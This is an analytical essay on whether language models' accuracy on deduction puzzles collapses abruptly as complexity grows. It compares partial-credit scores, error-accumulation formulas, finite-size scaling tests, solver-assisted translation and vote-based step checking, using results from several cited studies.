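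A language model that deduces cell by cell could fail in much the same way. Suppose it fills in 20 cells one after another, and each deduction relies on the earlier ones, so the first mistake spoils everything after it. With a constant error rate of about 4.2 percent per cell, it would solve 42 percent of the puzzles and fill in an average of 65 percent of the cells before its first mistake. If it then got the later cells right at the chance level of 25 percent, its cell accuracy would be 74 percent. If it got them all wrong, its cell accuracy would be 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The measured accuracy of 66 percent lies within that range, and the reported standard deviation of 0.4 is close to 0.37.

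This calculation weakens the test considerably. Bruun and Smart's figures rule out independent errors in the final cells, but they fit independent mistakes in the reasoning quite well if those mistakes carry forward. Cell accuracy gives partial credit for the answer, whereas the law for independent mistakes applies to the steps that lead to it.

Differences in difficulty between puzzles can also produce clustered errors. Lin and colleagues sampled 128 answers from GPT-4o for each puzzle. For large puzzles, the share with at least one right answer rose from 2.5 percent with a single sample to 49 percent with all 128. It would have risen to 96 percent if every puzzle had the same 2.5 percent chance of success on each attempt. For extra-large puzzles, the share rose from 0.5 to 7 percent, compared with the 47 percent expected from equal chances. Some puzzles were therefore far easier for the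 model than others in the same group, although part of this variation comes from mixing several sizes in each group. A model that usually solves the easy puzzles and almost never the hard ones would produce clustered errors even if its mistakes within each puzzle were independent.

### Both scores across all sizes

Comparing the two scores at several puzzle sizes is more informative because it also shows how they fall. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on ZebraLogic puzzles and tested it on 700 others. The last column of this table gives their cell accuracy corrected for the chance level, which differs between groups.

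| Group | Puzzles solved | Cells right | Cells, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 91.5% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Medium | 88.8% | 92.2% | 89% |
| Large | 78.3% | 88.2% | 85% |
| Extra-large | 20.4% | 40.5% | 27% |

Giving partial credit for correct cells barely changes the curve. From large to extra-large puzzles, puzzle accuracy falls by 58 points and raw cell accuracy by 48. After the correction for chance, cell accuracy also falls by 58 points.

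This is clearest in the six-house puzzles, because their chance level is always one in six. The model answered between 23 and 33 puzzles of each size.

| Attributes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 85% | 83% | 46% | 0% | 3% |
| Cells right | 95% | 93% | 67% | 20% | 25% |
| Cells, corrected for chance | 94% | 92% | 60% | 4% | 10% |

With five attributes, the model does hardly better than a blind guess on either score. A constant error rate per cell and a strict score cannot explain this drop, even if mistakes carry forward. At a constant rate, a model with a corrected score of 92 percent on 18 cells would still score about 87 percent on 30, but this one scored 4 percent. The expected number of mistakes would have to rise more than a hundredfold between those sizes. Such a rise is conceivable for a model that has to search, since the number of possible arrangements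 rises by a factor of about 500,000.

Unreadable answers explain part of the drop. Ali and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens and required each one to contain a formal version of every clue, the reasoning and a table with exact column headings. Of the 113 extra-large puzzles that the model failed, between 39 and 48 had missing or badly formatted answers. (The categories add up to more than 113, apparently because nine failures appear in two of them.) When such answers are excluded, the model solves about 30 percent of the extra-large puzzles and 84 percent of the large ones, so most of the drop remains. The token limit may also have caused some of the remaining failures, if the model cut its reasoning short to make room for the table.

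These figures come from one small model, and a larger one might show a different pattern. Still, they are the most direct evidence on the question for logic puzzles, and they suggest that strict scoring alone does not create the collapse.

### Where partial credit flattens the slope

On a different task, partial credit removes most of the drop. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, asked models to explain something from one requested perspective, such as the economic causes of the fall of Rome, and included the relevant facts in the prompts. The explanations follow chains of one to three links, which Kim and Kim extracted from textbooks. A second model judged which links each answer contained. Under strict scoring, an answer gets credit for a chain only if it contains every link.

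Averaged over three models, the share of required chains that the answers covered fell by 34.4 points as the chains grew from one link to three. When Kim and Kim gave partial credit for each link, the drop was 13.6 points, so about 60 percent of the original drop came from the scoring.

GPT-5's results are close to what we would expect if it reproduced each link independently of the others. Its strict score fell from 97.5 percent on one-link chains to 60.9 percent on three-link chains, where its partial-credit score was about 85 percent. If each of three links independently had an 85 percent chance of being correct, about 61 percent of chains would be complete. The other two models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, completed somewhat more chains than independence predicts. But the score declined even with partial credit, so longer chains also made each link harder to reproduce.

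The task combines deduction with choosing which facts from the prompt to include, and an omitted link does not make the next one false. In a grid puzzle, by contrast, a wrong deduction becomes a premise for later ones. This may explain why partial credit flattens this task's curve but not the grid puzzle's.

Partial credit can also reveal some ability in grid puzzles where the strict score is close to zero. Jahara, Dredze and Levy (2025), in *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles*, counted the swaps needed to correct a model's table. The models were older ones, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most solved almost none of the puzzles with four people and four categories (counting names as one). In the version without gender stereotypes, correcting Llama's matching of people to the values of one category took an average of 1.54 swaps, compared with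 about 1.92 for a random matching.

With three categories instead of four, the average was 1.33. Llama's score was therefore about 31 percent of the way from guessing to a perfect matching on the smaller puzzles, and 20 percent on the larger ones. The decline is gentle, but it starts from a low level. Jahara and colleagues' results show that a model can have partial success and still get zero under a strict score. They provide little evidence about a model that starts near 100 percent and then collapses.

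### Probabilities and proof steps

For problems whose answer is true, false or uncertain, a graded score could be the probability the model gives the correct answer. Suppose this probability falls from 40 to 30 percent as a problem gets harder, while the probability of one wrong answer rises from 30 to 40 percent. The model's most probable answer switches from right to wrong, though each probability has changed by only ten points. Across many problems, these switches occur at different levels of complexity, so average accuracy need not drop suddenly.

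A written chain of thought makes this score less useful. By the time the model reaches its final word, the reasoning has usually determined that word, so the probability of the correct answer is close to 0 or 100 percent. Researchers could instead sample many chains for each problem and measure the share that end correctly. But the average of that share over many problems is the average accuracy of sampled answers. This re-scoring can show that a model sometimes solves a problem it usually fails, but it will not make a sharp drop in average accuracy gradual. On exam questions, Du and colleagues also found a threshold in the probability of the correct answer.

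Checking the individual proof steps is a better test, because it would show whether errors become more frequent as problems get harder. Zhang and colleagues report neither step accuracy nor answer probabilities across their levels of LoCM, so the claim of a phase transition in deduction is still based on whether the final answer was right. Most of the models they tested are open, so both measures would be fairly easy to collect.

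Ali and colleagues checked individual steps but did not break down step validity by puzzle size. Their model wrote its deductions in a formal notation, and a solver tested whether each one followed from the clues. Of the steps the solver could parse, 99 percent were valid in both solved and failed puzzles. Failed attempts were shorter, averaging 9 lines of reasoning compared with 22 in successful ones. The model made an average of 2.1 new deductions on extra-large puzzles, compared with 4.9 on large ones.

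The model's accuracy seems to have collapsed because it stopped making useful deductions, not because it made many invalid ones. It then filled in the table anyway or gave no readable table. This resembles the shortened chains of thought that the Apple group saw on its largest puzzles, although the token limit may again have played a part. The solver also relied on the model's translation of the clues, so a step could count as valid even if it followed from a misread clue.

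The training affected how the model failed. Ali and colleagues also trained a version without the reward for new deductions. When it failed, it wrote an average of 49 lines, and only 82 percent of its readable steps were valid. This version kept making mistakes, whereas the version trained with the reward stopped early, so a step score that detects one kind of failure may miss the other.

### Why no score is neutral

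The 99 percent is an extreme case of a graded score that hides a failure. The model scores almost perfectly on puzzles it cannot solve because the score is the share of its steps that are valid. This does not penalise missing steps, so a person who stopped after two correct deductions would get full marks.

Cell accuracy can also hide large differences in how many puzzles models solve. Ali and colleagues trained a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model in the same two ways. Both versions got about 60 percent of the cells right, but the one trained with the full set of rewards solved 54 percent of the puzzles and the other only 19 percent.

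Partial credit can lower a score as well as raise it. *PhysMent* (2026), a test of physics problems, gives both a strict score and a graded one that counts correct parts of an answer. GPT-5.5 scored 50 percent on the strict measure and 58 percent on the graded one, while GLM-5 scored 45 and 35 percent. GLM-5 more often reached the right final value but got intermediate results wrong. The gap between the two models grows from 5 points to 23 under graded scoring. Neither figure is the true difference in ability, since the two scores measure different things, the result and the parts.

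A scoring rule also reflects a judgement about how much partial success is worth. The Accurate Differentiation Rate deliberately gives no credit for it, requiring correct answers to both of two nearly identical formulas. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Vietnam's school-leaving exam gives partial credit, but a candidate who judges three of a question's four statements correctly gets 0.50 points, not 0.75. The mark therefore depends on how errors cluster within questions. At Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy, the same number of errors can give between 0.869 and 0.932 points per question. If errors cluster differently as problems get harder, a curve of marks against difficulty can bend even if the share of correct parts stays the same.

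## Whether the drop is abrupt and sharpens with size

A collapse in accuracy that remains under partial-credit scoring can still be gradual. For deduction problems, the most detailed evidence on the shape of the drop is Zhang and colleagues' table of accuracy for 16 models at nine levels of LoCM. The table shows fairly well how abrupt the drops are, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they sharpen with size, which is what distinguishes a phase transition from a crossover.

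### Three accuracy curves, level by level

The curves of three models show the range. The second row for each gives the chance-corrected score, with a chance level of one third.

| Level of LoCM | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 85.1% | 74.9% | 60.0% | 54.3% | 37.4% | 38.9% | 36.6% | 33.3% |
| corrected | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
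| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.0% | 91.2% | 87.4% | 82.6% | 70.1% | 70.4% | 59.1% | 53.5% | 43.5% |
| corrected | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 94.6% | 82.3% | 84.1% | 79.0% | 70.1% | 45.5% | 32.0% | 34.3% |
| corrected | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy declines fairly steadily, losing 10, 10, 15, 6 and 17 points over the first five steps, and then stays at a floor close to one third. A straight line from level 1 to level 6 is within 5.4 points of the accuracy at every level in between. GPT-4.1 Mini has no obvious abrupt drop. A line that falls 6.5 points per level is within 4.4 points of all nine of its values.

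Qwen3-14B provides the strongest evidence of an abrupt drop. Its accuracy stays around 80 percent from level 3 to level 5, then falls to 70 percent at level 6, 46 percent at level 7 and 32 percent at level 8.

How reliable these differences are depends on the number of problems at each level. Level 1 probably holds only about 60 of the 1,500 problems, because 11 of the 16 models have a level-1 score that is a whole number of sixtieths (57/60 is 95.0 percent, for example). The other eight levels would then average 180 problems each. With 180 problems, an accuracy near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two neighbouring levels has a margin of about 10.

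Qwen2.5-7B's 17-point drop is therefore hard to distinguish from its 10- and 15-point drops. Qwen3-14B's 25-point drop is clearly real, although its true size could be from about 15 to 35 points. It is also the largest of the 128 steps in the table, and the largest of many noisy measurements usually overstates the true value.

A smooth logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, a midpoint and a width. Fitted to the chance-corrected scores, it comes within about 5 points of every accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Mini. These gaps are within sampling error, so describing those two curves doesn't require critical intervals. The logistic curve fits Qwen3-14B poorly, missing levels 3, 6 and 8 by 9 or 10 points, roughly three standard errors each time. Qwen3-14B's measured accuracy dips early, levels off and then falls faster than the fitted curve, much like the curves with two critical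 intervals that Zhang and colleagues describe.

But the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model from the same family falls to 35 percent at level 4, rises to 53 percent at level 6 and drops to 23 percent at level 8, well below chance. None of the explanations in dispute predicts an 18-point rise on harder problems. Unreadable answers may have caused it. The prompt asked for a fixed format, and Zhang and colleagues used a set of rules to recover malformed answers. Those rules may have worked better on some problems than on others. Until someone excludes this possibility, a 25-point drop in another model in the family is weak evidence of a change in how it reasons.

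### The effect of the complexity scale

How abrupt a drop looks also depends on the scale used for complexity. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, plotting accuracy against the number of disks gives a different curve from plotting it against the number of moves. In the extreme case, if complexity were defined as a model's own failure rate, its accuracy curve would be a straight line.

How steep Qwen3-14B's later drop is relative to its earlier one depends on the scale used for difficulty. Suppose that the nine levels are equally wide and cover LoCM values from 1.4 to 9.7, the range in Zhang and colleagues' length control. The model loses 12 points between levels 2 and 3 and 25 points between levels 6 and 7, so the later drop is twice as steep on the LoCM scale. But LoCM is a square root, so one unit covers far more operators and hops at the high end than at the low end. Measured against the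 weighted count under the root, the two drops are about equally steep, at 2.1 and 1.9 points per unit. On a logarithmic scale, the later drop is more than four times as steep.

Zhang and colleagues give a second reason for using the square root, besides its better correlation with accuracy. The weighted count has a long tail, so equal-width levels on that scale would put most problems into a few levels and leave little detail around the transition. This is a sensible reason to use the square root when choosing where to measure, but it does not show which scale is right for judging steepness. They also prefer the full metric to counts of single operators because its curves are smoother and fall more consistently. That preference is hard to reconcile with using the metric to show that accuracy falls abruptly.

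The same assumption about the levels gives rough width ratios. After squaring to undo the root, they are about 20 for GPT-4.1 Mini (extrapolating slightly beyond level 9), 13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 21.9 for independent mistakes. Even Qwen3-14B's curve, the most abrupt of the three, is therefore far from vertical, and GPT-4.1 Mini's is about as gradual as independent mistakes would make it.

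A scale that depends on chosen weights should at least be tested with other weights. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, did this for a similar scale applied to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. They gave logical conjunctions a weight of 1 and causal conditionals a weight of 4, among others, then varied the weights in 123 ways. Their main conclusions held every time. Zhang and colleagues recalculated their scale's correlation with accuracy after removing one type of operator at a time. A more direct test would change the weights and check whether the critical intervals move.

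### Cliffs that averaging can hide

Averaging can have the opposite effect and make abrupt drops look gradual. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of ten kinds of problem, and a model's accuracy falls from 100% to zero at 4 steps on the first kind, 8 on the second, and so on up to 40. Its average accuracy would fall by only ten points every four steps.

The average over all 16 models in Zhang and colleagues' table falls from 92 percent at level 1 to 48 percent at level 6, losing between 7 and 10 points at every step. One of the models drops by 25 points in a single step, but the average does not show this.

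A single model's curve is also an average, because problems with the same LoCM can differ a great deal in difficulty. Paquin and Jain measured how large such differences can be on MMLU. They took the answers of 1,000 models to 14,042 questions and fitted a logistic formula to each question,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* the question's difficulty and *k* how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Nine measures of a question's text, including the weighted scale, explained only 3.6 percent of the variation in difficulty. A neural network that read the whole question and its answer options explained about 13 percent. Exam questions depend heavily on factual knowledge, so the text of a logic problem should predict its difficulty better than this, though far from perfectly.

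To look for hidden cliffs, a researcher could give a model each problem many times. If the model has a cliff on every problem, it will solve most of them either almost always or almost never. If its reliability declines smoothly, many problems near the middle of the curve will have intermediate success rates, such as 30 or 60 percent. Zhang and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, where repeated attempts usually give the same answer, so their data cannot show which pattern holds.

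Hidden abrupt drops on individual problems would not support the original claim. If each problem has its own breaking point, and these points are spread over a wide range of LoCM, then there is no critical LoCM at which a model's reasoning fails.

### How to test for a transition

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to apply finite-size scaling to a neural network. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Researchers often call this a phase transition, usually based on one steep curve. Bi and colleagues argue that such a curve cannot support the claim without a suitable size variable and order parameter.

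The task was addition on a clock face with *p* hours, where 8 + 7 is 3 if *p* is 12. The size variable was *p*, because raising it enlarges the task without changing the network or its training. The control parameter was the fraction *f* of all possible sums that the network saw in training.

The order parameter, *m*, is computed from the network's internal activity on sums it had not trained on. It is the logarithm of a ratio: the variation along the five directions in which this activity varies most, divided by the variation along all the others. It is larger when a few directions dominate the activity than when the activity spreads over many.

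They trained 50 copies of the network for each combination of ten training fractions and 13 prime values of *p* from 53 to 251, which makes 6,500 networks for addition alone. The curve of *m* against *f* got steeper as *p* grew, which is the simplest sign of a transition.

The next test uses a quantity called the Binder cumulant,

*U* = 1 − ⟨*m*⁴⟩ / (3⟨*m*²⟩²),

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the 50 copies. *U* describes how the values of *m* are distributed, whatever units they are in. At a true transition, *U* does not depend on the system's size, while on either side of it *U* changes with size. The curves for different sizes therefore cross at the transition. In a smooth crossover, they have no common crossing point. Bi and colleagues found that the curves crossed near *f* = 0.39, and that the crossing did not drift noticeably as *p* increased.

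The last test, like the one for quark matter, checks whether a peak keeps growing with size or levels off. Here the peak is in how much the 50 copies differ from one another. Bi and colleagues compared a power of *p*, which grows without limit, with a curve proportional to 1 − e^(−*cp*), which levels off. The power law fitted better by 11.4 points on a standard measure of fit. In a second set of runs, with *p* up to 397 and closely spaced training fractions, the margin was 16.8 points.

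The method's main strength is that each of these tests could have given the opposite result. But the sizes cover less than a factor of ten, and the power law was compared with only one simple alternative, which did worse. The estimated crossing point moved from 0.390 in the first set of runs to 0.418 in the second. Bi and colleagues could not tell whether *m* jumps at the transition or changes continuously, and they limit their claim to one small network on modular arithmetic.

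### What could grow in a deduction problem

The current deduction tests have no equivalent of *p*. A finite-size test needs separate quantities for system size and the control parameter. In random 3-SAT, these are the number of variables and the ratio of clauses to variables. LoCM combines size and difficulty in one number, so each model has only one curve, with no curves at other sizes to compare it with. Hou and colleagues' tasks have the same limitation, because the length *N* is both the problem size and the quantity on the horizontal axis, so Hou and colleagues describe the drop as a finite-size crossover.

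A deduction test could distinguish a real transition from a measurement artefact. It could use problems with 10, 20, 40 and 80 statements and vary the number of rules per statement at each size. If the model has a transition, the accuracy curves should get steeper with size and cross near the same ratio of rules to statements. The correct answers would have to stay balanced between true, false and uncertain at every point. Otherwise, a threshold in the problems could produce the same pattern, as it does for models that answer "satisfiable" to nearly every formula.

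Model size is a more convenient choice because the data already exist. Bi and colleagues reject it for their purposes because, they argue, a wider or deeper network is a different system rather than a larger version of the same one. Models in a commercial family are even harder to compare because they may also differ in training. It is still worth checking whether the curves narrow as models grow.

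Zhang and colleagues' table allows a rough estimate of how sharp the drop is. Few of the curves cover the full range from 90 to 10 percent, so the estimate divides the LoCM at which the chance-corrected score is 25 percent by the LoCM at which it is 75 percent. A lower ratio means a sharper drop. If mistakes were independent, the ratio would be about 2.2 for every model. In the Gemma 3 family, it falls from 2.6 at 4 billion parameters to 2.1 at 12 billion and about 1.5 at 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, it falls only from 2.1 at 3 billion to 1.8 at 32 billion. In Qwen3, it stays around 1.9 between 1.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, excluding the model whose accuracy rises in the middle.

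These figures again assume nine equally wide levels, and the points where the curves cross 25 and 75 percent are often uncertain by half a level or more. At best, the figures are weak evidence of sharpening in one of the three families.

A separate difficulty is whether test accuracy can serve as the order parameter. Bi and colleagues do not accept it because it does not measure how the network organises information internally. Krakauer and colleagues similarly hold that critical behaviour requires a new internal organisation that allows a new and simpler description of the system. They cite as more persuasive evidence unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on an image-recognition network, in which the statistical pattern of the weights changed qualitatively at the same point where the error peaked.

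Mathematicians define a sharp threshold using only a success rate and a size, so a set of accuracy curves could establish one without examining the model's internals. To call it a phase transition in the model, researchers would also need to find an internal change. The weights are the same for every problem on a curve, so this change would have to appear in the model's activity, for example as a different pattern of attention on problems just above the critical complexity.

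### Whether better models would have sharper drops

The drop could also sharpen as models improve and stay accurate on longer problems. In this case, the model's reach takes the place of system size, and the drop sharpens if its width ratio tends to 1 as reach increases. The formulas for accumulating errors fit existing data about equally well, but they make different predictions about whether this happens.

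With a constant error rate, the width ratio is 21.9 however good the model is. Raju and Netrapalli's formula also gives a constant ratio, but a smaller one. With two error directions (*q* = 2), the accuracy at length *c* is 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)), where *r* is the noise rate. Accuracy is 90 percent when 1/(*rc*²) is ln 10, or about 2.303, and 10 percent when it is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Dividing the first value by the second cancels *r* and gives a ratio of 21.9 between the squared lengths, so the ratio between the lengths is its square root, about 4.7. The noise rate cancels for any *q*, because the length appears only in the combination *rc*².

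Hou and colleagues' formula, exp(−*bNa*^(*N*−1)), behaves differently. Accuracy is 90 percent at the length *N*₉₀ where *bNa*^(*N*−1) is 0.105, and 10 percent at the length *N*₁₀ where it is 2.303. Dividing the two conditions and taking logarithms gives

ln(*N*₁₀/*N*₉₀) + (*N*₁₀ − *N*₉₀) ln *a* = ln 21.9 ≈ 3.08.

The first term is positive, so the drop can never be wider than 3.08/ln *a* steps. If *a* is 1.02, the limit is 156 steps, no matter how long the problems are. If *b* shrinks while *a* stays fixed, the drop moves to longer and longer problems but cannot get wider than this limit, so the width ratio tends to 1.

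| Error parameter (*e*, *r* or *b*) | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli, *q* = 2 | Hou and colleagues, *a* = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (*b* = 0.005) | 21.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| One tenth | 21.9 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| One hundredth | 21.9 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| One thousandth | 21.9 | 4.7 | 1.6 |

The last column meets the definition of a sharp threshold when the model's reach is used as the size variable. The formula is nevertheless smooth and has no critical point for any particular model, so a smooth law of errors is compatible with a sharp threshold.

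The other formulas that Hou and colleagues fitted also differ in how the drop's sharpness can change. The stretched exponential, which fits most of their curves best, has a width ratio of 21.9^(1/*γ*), which changes only if *γ* does. The quadratic law always gives a ratio between 4.7 and 21.9. The logistic curve sharpens if its midpoint moves out while its width in steps stays the same, and keeps its shape if both grow in proportion.

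The prediction of sharpening also depends on *a* staying fixed, but *a* varies across Hou and colleagues' 19 curves. In their formula, the shape of a curve depends only on the half-length multiplied by ln *a*. If *a* were fixed, this product would grow in proportion to the half-length, which varies almost fiftyfold, from 7 to 344 steps. The fitted products vary only about tenfold, from 0.21 to 2.15. So *a* is at least 1.03 on the curve with the shortest half-length and at most 1.006 on the one with the longest. But the curves come from different tasks, so they do not show what happens to *a* when a better model attempts the same task.

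Hou and colleagues also divided every length by the curve's half-length and plotted all 19 curves together. The points fell in a common band, with a scatter no larger than the typical statistical error. In physics, curves that overlap after rescaling can indicate a common law. Hou and colleagues note that the overlap is weaker evidence here, because the rescaling forces every curve through 50 percent at the same place. The widths of the curves still differ by much more than their margins of error.

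Raju and Netrapalli's fits compare models on the same tasks, and they mostly point away from sharpening. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower *q*, which means a wider drop, than the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash on six of the eight tasks. (One of the six is ordinary addition, where the formula failed for Pro.) In list reversal, Pro's accuracy drops later than Flash's, with a half-length of about 174 items compared with about 66, but also more gradually, with a width ratio of about 5.2 compared with 2.6.

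Paquin and Jain found that accuracy on MMLU falls more steeply in more able models as questions require deeper reasoning, even after allowing for guessing. This is only weak evidence of sharpening, because a fall that is steeper per unit of depth may not be narrower relative to the depth at which it occurs, and exam questions are a poor substitute for long chains of deduction.

The formulas also differ in how much warning shorter problems would give. Suppose a future model has a half-length of 1,000 steps and attempts problems of 500 steps. With a constant error rate, it would fail on 29 percent of them. Raju and Netrapalli's formula with *q* = 2 gives 6 percent. Hou and colleagues' formula with *a* fixed at 1.02 gives about 2 in 100,000.

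An experiment to decide between them would not be especially difficult. Researchers could give one deduction task to a series of models with longer and longer half-lengths, and use Hou and colleagues' method to measure whether the drop narrows, keeps its shape or widens as models improve. Hou and colleagues measured steepness with a standard error of about 0.04, where independent mistakes would give a steepness of 2.

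## Whether better models, more computation or decomposition move the threshold

The explanations also differ on how far the drop should move when a model improves. Zhang and colleagues call the collapse intrinsic partly because neither prompting nor fine-tuning seemed to change where one small model's accuracy started to fall. If independent mistakes cause the collapse, though, a model that makes a tenth as many per step should get ten times as far. Hou and colleagues' formula, in which the error rate rises with length, predicts a smaller gain. With *a* = 1.02, cutting *b* from 0.005 to 0.0005 moves the half-length from 51 steps to about 123.

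### Newer models on the same puzzles

The ZebraLogic grid puzzles allow a fairly direct comparison between older and newer models. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models on them with the original limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from July 2025 solved 96 percent of the medium puzzles, 55 percent of the large ones and 6.5 percent of the extra-large ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 29, 4 and 1 percent in the original tests. The drop in accuracy moved from the medium puzzles to the large ones.

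They also made 400 larger puzzles, called ZebraExtreme, with seven or eight houses and up to ten attributes. The same Qwen3 model solved two of them.

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models in April and October 2026 on very hard 9×9 sudokus (Sudoku-Extreme), sudokus with irregular boards (Snowflake Sudoku), and shortest-path problems in 30×30 mazes (Maze-Hard).

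| Puzzle | Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 (April) | Claude Opus 5.5 (October) | GPT-6 Astra (October) | GPT-6.1 Sol (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 0% each | 54% | 68% | 44% |
| Snowflake Sudoku | 0% each | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Maze-Hard | 0% each | 26% | 26% | 12% |

The October figures are based on only 50 puzzles of each kind, but the improvement is far too large to be noise. Better models may not be the only reason. The October models could use up to 100,000 tokens and an hour per puzzle, while Davis and colleagues do not give the April settings. The October models needed fewer than 4,000 tokens on average for a Snowflake puzzle, and the April set included some easier ones, so it is surprising that GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 in April. A low reasoning setting might explain this.

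Some of the remaining failures on the mazes are formatting errors. Each model returned a malformed grid for 16 to 18 of the 50 mazes, almost always because one row had 29 characters instead of 30.

Other tests show the same progress. On the 300 puzzles of *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one, Gemini 3 Pro 13 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, on six general benchmarks, the tasks first solved by newer models tend to be harder. But a success rate on a fixed set of puzzles gives little information about how far the drop in accuracy has moved, or whether its shape has changed.

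*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) varies the number of steps from 5 to 50 and estimates the probability that a model gets each step right. In its grid task, the estimate was 92 to 93 percent for the three strongest models, 69 percent for GPT-4o mini and 63 percent for Llama 3.3. The last two models' accuracy had collapsed by the time problems reached 15 steps. At constant error rates, they would solve less than 1 percent of 15-step problems and the stronger models about 30 percent, so no critical point is needed to explain the difference. In a symbolic pointer-following task, Claude's estimated step accuracy was 98.7 percent, and it solved 55 percent of 50-step problems, close to the 52 percent expected at a constant error rate. These figures agree partly because the benchmark estimates step accuracy from the same results.

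The failure on its third task, about social logic, looks more like an intrinsic limit. Almost every model fell to about zero beyond five steps, however well it did on the other tasks. But five steps was the shortest length tested, so a model that starts to fail at two steps would look much the same as one that starts to fail at four.

*GraphNIAH* (2026) tested graph search on newer models than Rameshkumar and colleagues did, but its questions, about real-world graphs in long texts, are too different from theirs to compare where accuracy drops. Every model's accuracy still fell with depth, though at different points. When the connected part of the graph grew from 100 to 250, GPT-5.6 Sol and three Gemini models fell from 69–88 percent to 43–67 percent, while GPT-5.6 Luna and the Qwen3.5 models stayed within 36–54 percent. The latter group looks more robust mainly because its accuracy was already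 lower on the smaller graphs.

In Zhang, Chen and Chen's paired test, GPT-5 did far better on the same satisfiability formulas than models without reasoning training, so where accuracy falls does not depend only on the problem's structure.

Changing the training data can also move the drop, even if the network's design stays the same. Davis and colleagues trained a small transformer to fill in all the cells of a Snowflake Sudoku at once. After training on boards of orders 4 to 6 (a measure of their size), it solved 81 percent of puzzles at order 7 but only 3 percent at order 10. After training on orders 6 to 8, with about 50 percent more puzzles, it solved 72 percent at order 10. The transformer is a specialised network rather than a language model, but the result shows that a steep drop can reflect the range of sizes in the training data.

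### Longer answers and a logic solver

A short token limit can cause a drop in accuracy by itself. Skaisgiris and colleagues built a system in which a language model translates each clue into a call to a program, and a solver then finds the arrangement that satisfies all the clues. This table shows the share of puzzles the system solved when OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b translated the clues in a single attempt.

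| | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large | ZebraExtreme, smaller | ZebraExtreme, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 30,720 | 30,720 |
| Puzzles solved | 97% | 90% | 58% | 8% | 86% | 59% |

The token limit very probably caused the apparent collapse in the first four columns, although an appendix describes the settings somewhat differently. With 7.5 times as many tokens, the same system did far better on puzzles with vastly more possible arrangements.

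More tokens do not always help. Without the solver, gpt-oss-20b used all 30,720 tokens on every ZebraExtreme puzzle and never gave an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reached its 100,000-token limit on 14 of the 23 hard sudokus it failed, so a higher limit might have let it solve some of those. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, GPT-5 solved all five normal Dominosa puzzles with about 40,000 tokens each, but none of the five hard ones, on which it used only about 22,000. It seems to have stopped on the hard ones for some reason other than a token limit.

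The solver raised the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on extra-large puzzles from 6.5 to 88.5 percent when the model could revise its translation of the clues after the solver found no solution or more than one. In most of the puzzles it could not solve alone, the model could therefore translate the clues well enough but could not do the deduction.

### Voting on each of a million moves

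Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model without reasoning training, and requested each move separately. Each prompt contained the solution method, the current position and the previous move. They sampled answers for each move until one answer led every other by three votes.

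Suppose the model is right with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* votes ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* votes ahead. The second sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*, because it replaces *k* right votes with *k* wrong ones. This holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

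1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If the model makes one mistake per thousand moves, a small increase in the required lead has a huge effect:

| Required lead | Error rate per move after voting | Chance of a perfect 20-disk solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in a thousand | practically 0% |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

With a lead of three, the half-length rises from about 700 moves to about 700 million, which is equivalent to adding about 20 disks. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even longer tasks need few extra votes.

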